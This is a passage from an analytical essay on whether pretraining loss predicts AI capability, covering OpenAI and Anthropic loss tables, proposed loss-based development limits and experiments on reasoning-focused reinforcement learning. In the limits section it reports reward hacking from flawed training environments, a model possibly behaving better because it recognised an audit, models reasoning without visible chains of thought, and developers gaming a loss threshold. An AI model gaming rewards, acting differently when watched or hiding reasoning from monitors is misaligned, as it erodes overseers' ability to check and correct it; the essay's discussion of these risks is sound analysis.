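| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
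| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | |

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
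| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
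| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The AECI scores slightly favour Claude because Anthropic tests its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at publicly available settings. Comparisons within one company are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the two.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Before reasoning models, there was good evidence that you could predict most of a model's abilities from its pretraining loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng et al., 2024) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on downstream tasks, regardless of their size or how much text they had trained on. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, and then began to rise.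 If the relationship between loss and performance had continued to hold, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 would have had about the same abilities.

The losses of the three models differ by 0.002, but their AECI scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had made larger than its predecessors, has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it. GPT-4.5 still beat GPT-4o by 10 points, so pretraining still raised scores, but more slowly at that time than whatever OpenAI did to o3.

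GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score is 10 points higher, so loss fell by 0.0028 for each point gained. At that rate, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would require loss to fall by 0.062, to about 0.842. OpenAI's loss was falling by 0.022 a year until early 2026, so pretraining alone would have taken roughly 2.8 years to produce the gain, whereas OpenAI released o3 11 months after GPT-4o.

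This calculation is ours, not Kaplan's, and it is weakly supported because the line is drawn through only two models. If GPT-4.5 had scored two points higher, the answer would be 2.3 years, and if it had scored two points lower, 3.5. We can check the line further out with GPT-6.2 Astra. At Astra's loss of 0.761, the line predicts a score of 178, and Astra scored 176.4. But Astra is a reasoning model and the two models used to draw the line are not, so the close match does not show that the line was right or that reinforcement learning hardly mattered. If later training added at least as much to Astra as it had to o3, pretraining can explain at most about 27 of the 49 points between GPT-4o and Astra, whereas the line implies 51.

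A better estimate of the loss reduction equivalent to one AECI point might therefore come from comparing o3 and Astra, which both had reasoning training. Between them the loss fell by 0.141 and the score rose by 27.4 points, or 0.0051 of loss per point. By that ratio, the jump to o3 was worth about five years of pretraining progress at the old rate. Even this could be too low, because OpenAI probably improved its reinforcement learning between the two models, which would account for some of the 27.4 points. So the jump seems to be worth at least two or three years of pretraining progress, and an upper limit is hard to give.

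Extrapolating back from Astra at the faster rate of 2026 suggests that OpenAI's pretraining reached 0.842 in about May 2026, a year after o3 but sooner than its old pace implied. A forecaster who expected that pace to continue would have missed both o3 and the later speed-up in pretraining.

Anthropic's three Sonnet models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their losses are nearly identical, but their AECI rose by 10.5 points in eight months. Of that rise, 7.6 points came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could write out a long chain of thought before answering. The other 2.9 points came with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which lacked that ability, so ordinary further training also produces gains that the loss does not measure.

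*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. That is the most likely explanation, but the equal losses show only that the gain didn't come from predicting OpenAI's code better. o3 was also able to think for longer, and OpenAI may have trained its base model on more mathematical text, which might improve its mathematics a lot but barely change its loss on code. Any gain from longer thinking would not appear in the loss record, because chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity, as Pachocki pointed out according to overfeed.news.

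The loss does better as a guide to the Claude models of 2026. For the seven with published scores, the correlation between loss and AECI is about −0.95, and a straight line predicts the scores to within about two points. Both quantities improve with time, so we would expect a strong correlation even if pretraining accounted for only part of the improvement in AECI. The order is also imperfect, since the unreleased model of August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points less.

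Pretraining loss seems to track capability well when a company improves pretraining and later training together, but badly when it improves only one of them. The years 2024 and 2025 were an extreme case of improvement in only one.

### The acceleration of 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses and let the fit determine where they meet, which put the break in February 2026. The second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. The fit leaves out OpenAI's unreleased model, whose loss is 0.029 lower than Astra's, or a little over two months of progress at the new rate. If OpenAI released that model in January 2027, it would fall close to the fitted line.

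This was a surprise in the opposite direction from o3. Because the scaling curve flattens, a company whose compute grows at a steady rate should see its loss fall ever more slowly. A company could increase its compute faster for a while, but not indefinitely. The floor also limits the total fall. On the Chinchilla curve, it is only 0.157 below Chinchilla's own loss. The floor for OpenAI's code is different and unknown, but the same logic applies. More compute alone is therefore unlikely to explain a sevenfold speed-up, unless the increase was enormous.

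Better methods are a more natural explanation. Improvements in the data, the architecture or the training procedure shift the whole curve downward, so a series of them can make the loss fall quickly at constant compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a METR staff member, speaking personally, who thinks that gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. AI systems may have found some of these improvements. Pachocki expects that kind of help to grow, and wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it had in mathematics. Since he placed the avalanche in the future, he presumably didn't think it was already the main cause of the 2026 figures.

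A less exciting explanation is that OpenAI had neglected pretraining and then caught up. thezvi points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and started to improve again with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, whose loss OpenAI roughly matched again only with GPT-5.5. OpenAI had thus shown in February 2025 that it could train a better predictor, but it then went back to base models with higher losses, which were probably smaller and cheaper to run, and focused on reasoning. Known improvements in pretraining could have accumulated in the meantime without appearing in any product. When OpenAI used them, several years of progress would have shown up within months.

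If OpenAI had spread the whole fall from GPT-3.5 to Astra evenly over the period, the loss would have dropped by 0.05 to 0.06 a year. That average is still more than twice METR's early rate, but the rate since February 2026 is only about three times the average, compared with seven times the early rate. As with capabilities earlier, catching up is a jump in level, while a lasting improvement in research is a change in slope. The two lead to different forecasts for 2027, because after a catch-up the rate should drop back towards the average. The unreleased model shows no sign of that yet, but it is only one model, from the same month as Astra.

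Anthropic's record favours the catch-up explanation, or at least one specific to OpenAI. From Claude 1 to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year. Between Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Fable 5.2 in the autumn, it fell by 0.013, a rate of at most about 0.03 a year. The speed-up for released models is therefore no more than about 1.5 times, far less than seven. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as plunging in 2026, and a drop early in the year is possible, because it gives no values between February 2025 and April 2026. The unreleased models suggest a faster decline, with loss falling by 0.013 in the three months from August to November. That is a rate of 0.052 a year, two and a half times the earlier average, but three models in three months can't establish a trend. Still, if a general improvement in pretraining methods had caused all of OpenAI's acceleration,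 the models released by its closest competitor would probably show more of it.

#### Doubts about the measurement

Some observers think the shape of OpenAI's curve may be partly an artefact, for example of a change in tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer. With GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to o200k, whose vocabulary is about twice as large, so it can often cover the same text with fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, which raises the loss per token even when the model is no worse.

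Suppose, as an invented example, that a file takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 950 with the new one. A loss of 0.904 per new token gives a total of 0.904 × 950, or about 859, which is 0.859 per old token. GPT-4o would then be a clear improvement on GPT-4's 0.91 rather than a negligible one, and pretraining would not have stalled in 2024. thezvi reports the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change of tokenizer. A correction would make the early decline steeper and METR's ratio smaller, but it would not affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 if those models share a tokenizer.

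OpenAI has also acknowledged that its held-out set is small. This matters less when comparing two models, because both are tested on the same text and an unusually difficult file raises both losses. The larger problem is that a small sample of one company's code may not represent everything else that a model learns. If a company added more code in similar languages and styles to its training mix, its model's loss on the sample would fall faster than its loss on text in general.

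Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about AI scaling, suggested that the shape of the graph might come from the way the loss was measured. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it could be true. Anthropic's record can't settle the question because it covers different models on different code. OpenAI could settle it by publishing losses per character, which don't depend on the tokenizer, for several kinds of text.

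#### Faster loss, but not faster capabilities

According to 机器之心, METR observed that the Epoch Capabilities Index did not speed up by nearly as large a factor as the improvement in pretraining loss. METR therefore considers the relationship between loss and capability unstable.

OpenAI's models improved faster on the AECI in the period when pretraining loss barely changed. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points in 11 months, or about 24 points a year, while the loss fell by 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by 27.4 points in 19 months, or about 17 a year, while the loss fell by 0.141. The index has no natural unit, so a point near 170 may represent more than a point near 130, and the second period includes most of 2025, before the acceleration began. Even so, the AECI scores show no sign of a sevenfold change like the one in the loss.

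This is also a reason to be careful with the phrase "pretraining has plateaued". Raschka read OpenAI's curve as confirmation that pretraining had not plateaued and was just boring next to reinforcement learning. thezvi read the same curve as showing that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Both can be right, because GPT-4.5 shows that pretraining still worked in early 2025, and the other models show that OpenAI mostly wasn't using it to improve its products. Forecasters had projected what pretraining could do, but the laboratories chose to improve other methods first.

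### Training compute no longer ranks the models

Pretraining loss at least measures something a model can do. Many forecasts started from training compute, which is further removed from capability and has become an even worse guide to it.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 scores much higher on Epoch's index. A forecaster who knew both compute figures in advance and still expected more compute to produce a higher score would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

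Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train Claude. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP each, often much less, including some that advanced the frontier. 10^26 FLOP is only about 170 times the compute used to train Chinchilla in 2022.

Kaplan attributes this to the speed of algorithmic progress, which he believes has become the main source of growth in capabilities. 机器之心 reports his view that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research. Laboratories still need huge amounts of compute to run experiments, produce synthetic training data and do reinforcement learning, and he calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research.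 Most of this compute is not counted in any single model's total, so a company's overall supply of chips may still predict its progress when the size of its largest training run does not.

Better pretraining alone can reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of ten or more. Magic, a small company, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer operations. The run used around half of GPT-3's pretraining compute and cost about $0.5 million. A run ten times larger, at about $4 million, outperformed every publicly available open base model on tests of perplexity. Magic estimates that a model this capable would cost more than $100 million by the usual scaling laws. These comparisons test pretrained models on text prediction, so the gains don't come from reinforcement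 learning.

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP instead of dates, which would help to separate the explanations for the 2026 losses. If the new models lie on the same curve as the old ones, OpenAI just used more compute, and if they lie well below it, the methods improved.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model using a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so they may not cover many of the most capable models of 2026. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a lower threshold of 10^25. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws largely assume that larger pretraining runs are the path to more advanced AI. A lower threshold would cover more models, but the laws would still rely on that assumption.

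### Should loss set a shared limit?

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as part of a proposal that AI developers adopt common limits and agree not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. The limits would depend on pretraining loss and other measurements.

Pachocki thinks that most of the techniques in modern AI, which seem separate and aimed at particular skills, are only "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining a predictor on a very large corpus. On this view, reinforcement learning helps a model make better use of what it gained in pretraining. Measuring what pretraining produces will then show where the field is going, even if it doesn't show how capable a particular model is today.

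The loss also has practical advantages. It is one number that reflects a wide range of abilities, and it does not hit a ceiling as AIME and FrontierMath scores did. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. If some dangerous ability tends to appear below a certain loss, the developer would have a warning before finishing the model. Pachocki notes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased model was already at 0.732. If the loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate, the company would enter that range in about February 2027. At the 2022 to 2025 rate, it would take another year and a half.

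Such a warning doesn't indicate what to expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk whom thezvi quotes, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. The observation about mathematics at 0.76 was made in hindsight, about a finished model that had undergone extensive reinforcement learning. o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o, so in that sense GPT-4o's pretraining would have supported o3's mathematics too, but the abilities appeared only when OpenAI found the right further training.

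Kaplan agrees that the loss is an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit. According to Faisal, he says that the loss sets "a lower bound" on what a model can do, but no upper bound. A model with a low loss will be at least fairly capable once its developer has finished training it, but a model with a higher loss might be more capable. A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scored 137, but not o3, which scored 149.

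Forecasters can still project pretraining loss to get a reasonable minimum for what future models will be able to do, as long as developers keep training them at least as well as before. The projection could never give a maximum, but many readers treated the central forecast as if it gave both.

#### Making a model look worse

Kaplan also argues that developers could manipulate the loss while giving up almost nothing. Developers usually lower the final loss by reducing the learning rate, the size of each correction to the model's parameters, near the end of pretraining. A company could change this schedule and report a higher loss, then recover the difference in later training. It could also add other objectives alongside next-token prediction, or use text diffusion, which generates a passage by repeatedly refining all of it and so has no directly comparable loss. Or it could leave the test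 text in a format that the model had rarely seen.

None of this requires a company to lie. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so nobody would complain if it rose. To look weaker on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a company would have to release a worse product or misreport its results, and an auditor would be more likely to notice that. This is a convincing argument against a rigid limit, but a weaker one against publishing the losses for information, because a company that gains nothing from a high loss has little reason to produce one.

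#### More reinforcement learning, and more risk?

A limit on pretraining loss would give laboratories a reason to train smaller base models much harder with reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this the more dangerous route. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each with its own tasks and rewards, and a flaw in one of them can teach the model to pursue a high score in ways nobody intended. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports the company's evidence that flawed environments contributed to some of its recent safety incidents.

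He supports the argument with results from four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. An automated audit scored each for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, which fits Kaplan's view that they generalise more reliably from training about how to behave.

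Kaplan rightly calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well because it noticed the audit. The four models, all from one company, differ in too many respects for us to infer much about pretraining in particular from a trend in their scores. Testing for a limit would require comparing a small model trained with very heavy reinforcement learning to an equally capable large model trained with less, and these four scores don't provide that comparison.

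OpenAI worries about the opposite danger. Its staff monitor models partly by reading their chains of thought, but a model with better pretraining can do more without writing any steps down. OpenAI has found that the range of tasks its models can complete this way grows as the loss falls. Kaplan accepts the finding and adds that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought have become somewhat harder to read, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control what it writes in its own more than earlier models could. He replies that the models that do the monitoring will also improve with pretraining. They may, but a better monitor doesn't help if the relevant reasoning is no longer written down. Of the reasons for watching the loss, this one seems the hardest to meet with a general capability index, since it concerns what a model can do without visible reasoning.

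Lorica also warns that laboratories that had stopped at a limit could use the pause to find better ways to train. Their published losses would not show this progress during the pause, and the next models after it could be much stronger. If the catch-up explanation is correct, OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2026 may already contain an example of this pattern, with a long flat stretch followed by a steep fall, even though no limit was in force.

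Kaplan would keep the loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. Of these additions, the measure of overall capability is the most important for forecasting. Anyone who had seen the AECI scores alongside the losses in December 2024 would have known that o1 was 15.5 points ahead of GPT-4o with no improvement in pretraining, four months before o3 went on sale.

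## Experiments that hold the pretrained model fixed

OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had the same pretraining loss and very different scores, but outsiders can't confirm that they had the same pretraining. Researchers can remove that doubt with a controlled experiment, in which they apply a new kind of training to a copy of a pretrained model and compare the copy with the original. Both had the same pretraining, so any difference in their scores must come from the later training or from the way the test was run. Anyone with enough chips can do this with an open-weight model, and DeepSeek ran the best-known such experiment.

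### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. The base model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and DeepSeek had pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers usually fine-tune a base model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped that step because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover.

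The reward came from fixed rules. A mathematics answer earned an accuracy reward if it matched the known result, and a program earned one if it passed a set of tests. Responses earned an equally weighted format reward if they put the reasoning and the answer in separately marked sections. The team did not use a second neural network as a judge, because models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale training.

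The learning rule was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Besides subtracting the group's average reward, it divides by the standard deviation. With G answers to a question and rewards r_1 to r_G, each answer's advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

R1-Zero generated 16 answers per question. If four are correct and all 16 follow the format, the mean accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, which gives each correct answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. To keep updates small, the objective stops rewarding a change once an answer's probability has moved outside a set range, and it includes a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy, which the team replaced every 400 steps.

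R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent with one answer per problem, and reached 86.7 percent with majority voting. The single-answer gain is 2.9 in log-odds, a little below the 3.3 between GPT-4o and o1. ARC Prize reported a smaller gain of 31 points for the same experiment because it compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, the finished chat model, instead of with the base model.

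The answers also grew steadily longer, into the thousands of tokens, although no rule rewarded length. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and answer length both jumped. The final score is therefore due to more inference compute as well as better use of it.

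DeepSeek-V3, R1-Zero and R1 share the same pretraining, so comparing their scores shows the effects of different later training. V3 had ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, R1-Zero had only reinforcement learning, and R1 had several alternating stages of both.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese school olympiad) | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% |
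| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

R1-Zero leads V3 by a wide margin in mathematics and science, ties with it on software repair, and does far worse at editing code and following instructions. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. The mathematics gap probably understates the effect of reasoning training because, as Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes, DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1.

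Memorised answers could explain some of the AIME score. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with test questions, but acknowledges in the supplement that this kind of filter misses paraphrases. Memorisation is less likely to explain the CNMO result because the base model's training text ended before that contest took place.

#### The cost of the gain

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning ran on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that cost $202,000. The whole R1 project, including R1-Zero, cost $294,000 at the same rate, so the earlier outside estimate of $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning was too high. None of these figures includes the preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

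Using the 6ND rule, we can estimate that pretraining with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is a guess at a typical rate, this took about 2.3 million GPU-hours. R1-Zero's extra training would then have added about 4 percent to that total.

### Whether the base model could already do it

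R1-Zero shows that later training can produce a large gain with pretraining fixed, but not whether that training created an ability or drew out one the base model already had. A score based on one answer per problem can't distinguish the two, because a model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts scores almost the same as one that never solves it.

Researchers use pass@k for this purpose. A problem counts as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass@k is the share of problems solved in this sense. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. To reduce noise, evaluators draw n attempts, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of them:

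pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct answers in ten attempts, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53.

A model trained with reinforcement learning can rank above its base model on pass@1 but below it on pass@100. For example, a base model might solve problem A 20 percent of the time and problem B 5 percent of the time. If the trained model solves A 90 percent of the time and never solves B, average pass@1 rises from 12.5 to 45 percent. Average pass@100 falls from 99.7 to 50 percent because the trained model can no longer solve B.

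Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual problems. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained versions scored higher with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. The scores below are from one of the runs, which used Qwen2.5-7B and Omni-MATH, a set of hard competition problems. The model had not trained on the test problems.

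| Training with GRPO | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also assigned the trained model's solutions a high enough probability to suggest it would readily have produced them itself, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model sample good solutions more often but does not give it new ones.

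Lucky guesses inflate the AIME scores when a model gets so many attempts, but they don't explain the reversal. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that a model could guess and read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest of the remaining ones. Of the six problems they could judge, the base model had at least one sound solution for five, and the trained model for four. The same reversal appears in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a whole suite of tests by luck.

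Some 2026 studies agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved every one of them when given 64 attempts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the internal workings of models and concluded that the training changed which outputs they were likely to produce, but not how they represented arithmetic errors internally. Neither finding is surprising for easy problems, which a base model has a good chance of solving anyway.

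Guo and colleagues lean towards elicitation. They think pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute can unlock it. They add in the supplement that V3-Base's pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many written-out chains of reasoning, as well as web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models.

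### A thousand examples

If the ability is already there, very little training should be enough to bring it out. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues tested this in *s1* (2025) without reinforcement learning. They collected 59,000 questions, had Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model, write out a solution to each, and kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to predict the text of those solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

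The model's score rose from 26.7 to 50 percent on AIME 2024 and from 49.0 to 56.6 percent on GPQA Diamond. The researchers gained a little more by making the model think longer, blocking each attempt to stop and adding the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the added word it reread the question and found three. This method raised the AIME score to 56.7 percent, which is only two more correct answers out of 30 problems.

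A thousand solutions can hardly teach a model much mathematics, particularly since the grader judged only 53.6 percent of them correct. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the result as proof that reasoning ability is latent in the pretrained weights. But AIME scores were about 30 points lower on average when the 1,000 examples were picked at random, or only for length or variety. Training on all 59,000 examples did not substantially improve on training with the selected 1,000.

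This evidence is weaker than it first looks, because the starting model had already been through a good deal of later training and the examples came from a stronger reasoning model. Learning from a teacher's written solutions is called distillation, and in Yue and colleagues' tests it behaved differently from reinforcement learning. Their distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base however many attempts each was given, so a teacher can add something that repeated sampling from the base does not find. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, which learned from 800,000 examples, scored 72.6 percent on AIME. The first thousand examples therefore gave roughly half of the gain available from distillation, though the two models had different teachers and slightly different starting points. A plausible reading is that the thousand examples taught the model to write more, check its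 work and start again, and that it already had most of the mathematics it needed.

### Problems the base model never solved

Critics of the elicitation view looked for problems that a base model can't solve in any practical number of attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites an early case from ProRL, a method that continues reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. ProRL extended what a model could do on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, where the starting model had done badly. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report on prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, is consistent with this. Scores improved by 54.8 percent on logic puzzles, compared with 14.7 percent in mathematics and 13.9 percent in coding. But these are average scores, which could also rise if the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve, and the starting model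 had already learned from R1's solutions.

Sun and colleagues built a cleaner test from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They created a programming language and new puzzles for it, so neither could have appeared in any model's pretraining data. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept every tape that contains a given sequence, such as green-green-red-blue-blue, and reject all others. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

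Plain GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve the model, because when every attempt fails, every advantage is zero. Giving partial credit for each test case a program passed helped for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled, with almost no program passing every test. When the researchers used partial credit as a warm-up and then switched back to pass-or-fail, the model's success rate stayed below 1 percent for another 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100 percent. The finished model solved the whole family of problems. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Those models could handle harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised, but mostly failed when a task required a different kind of idea.

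The Manufactoria result is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can create an ability. The base model failed in all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate is below about 0.02 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The result is narrow, because it comes from a small model and puzzles that share one template, and the training needed a reward that most real problems don't supply. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for training on a planned sequence of problems.

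#### Gains hidden by losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute how Yue and colleagues interpreted falling pass@k in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of success per attempt is about 1/8, and pass@256 is already 1 to fourteen decimal places. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model produces and so make it fail on other problems. Most updates in standard training come from problems like this. In their run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised pass@1 from 37.3 to 37.7 percent on two hard benchmarks and lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

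They then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so the total fell. The total can therefore hide real gains. Sampling noise can also produce false gains, because a problem with a 0.3 percent chance of success per attempt has a 46 percent chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts, and the same model may solve it in a second batch without any training. Chen and colleagues analysed this noise separately. They also ran an intervention that gives more convincing evidence of real gains. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

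The effect is modest, however. The improved method, which puts most of its weight on unsolved problems, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, or three more problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, pass@256 changed by at most 0.4 points, while pass@1 rose by 8.6 to 12.7 points. Even training designed to help a model solve new problems mostly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve, at least for this 7-billion-parameter model and its 7,500 training problems.

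#### A distinction of degree

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that helps reconcile the two sides. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so the chance of success falls exponentially with length. Suppose, for illustration, that a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70 percent of the time. The whole solution then succeeds 0.08 percent of the time, and even 256 attempts would probably all fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95 percent, the whole solution succeeds 36 percent of the time. Training that only improves steps the model could already perform can therefore enable it to solve problems it almost never solved before.

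On this account, whether an ability is "latent" or "new" depends partly on the unit of measurement, since the steps were latent but the complete solution was, for practical purposes, new. This account also fits the view in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the dispute, that the outcome depends on how close the base model already is to the task. Reinforcement learning sharpens what a model does well and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reaches a similar conclusion. Its short runs mostly elicited existing ability, but 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent even under a lenient marking rule, which the paper treats as a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

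For the leading models of 2024 and 2025, it remains uncertain how much reinforcement learning created new abilities and how much it elicited ones the base model already had. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run produced about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total, from a model with about a hundredth of the parameters. A longer run might create more new abilities, but a larger base model also has more existing ones to elicit.

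### Success on the first attempt is a capability

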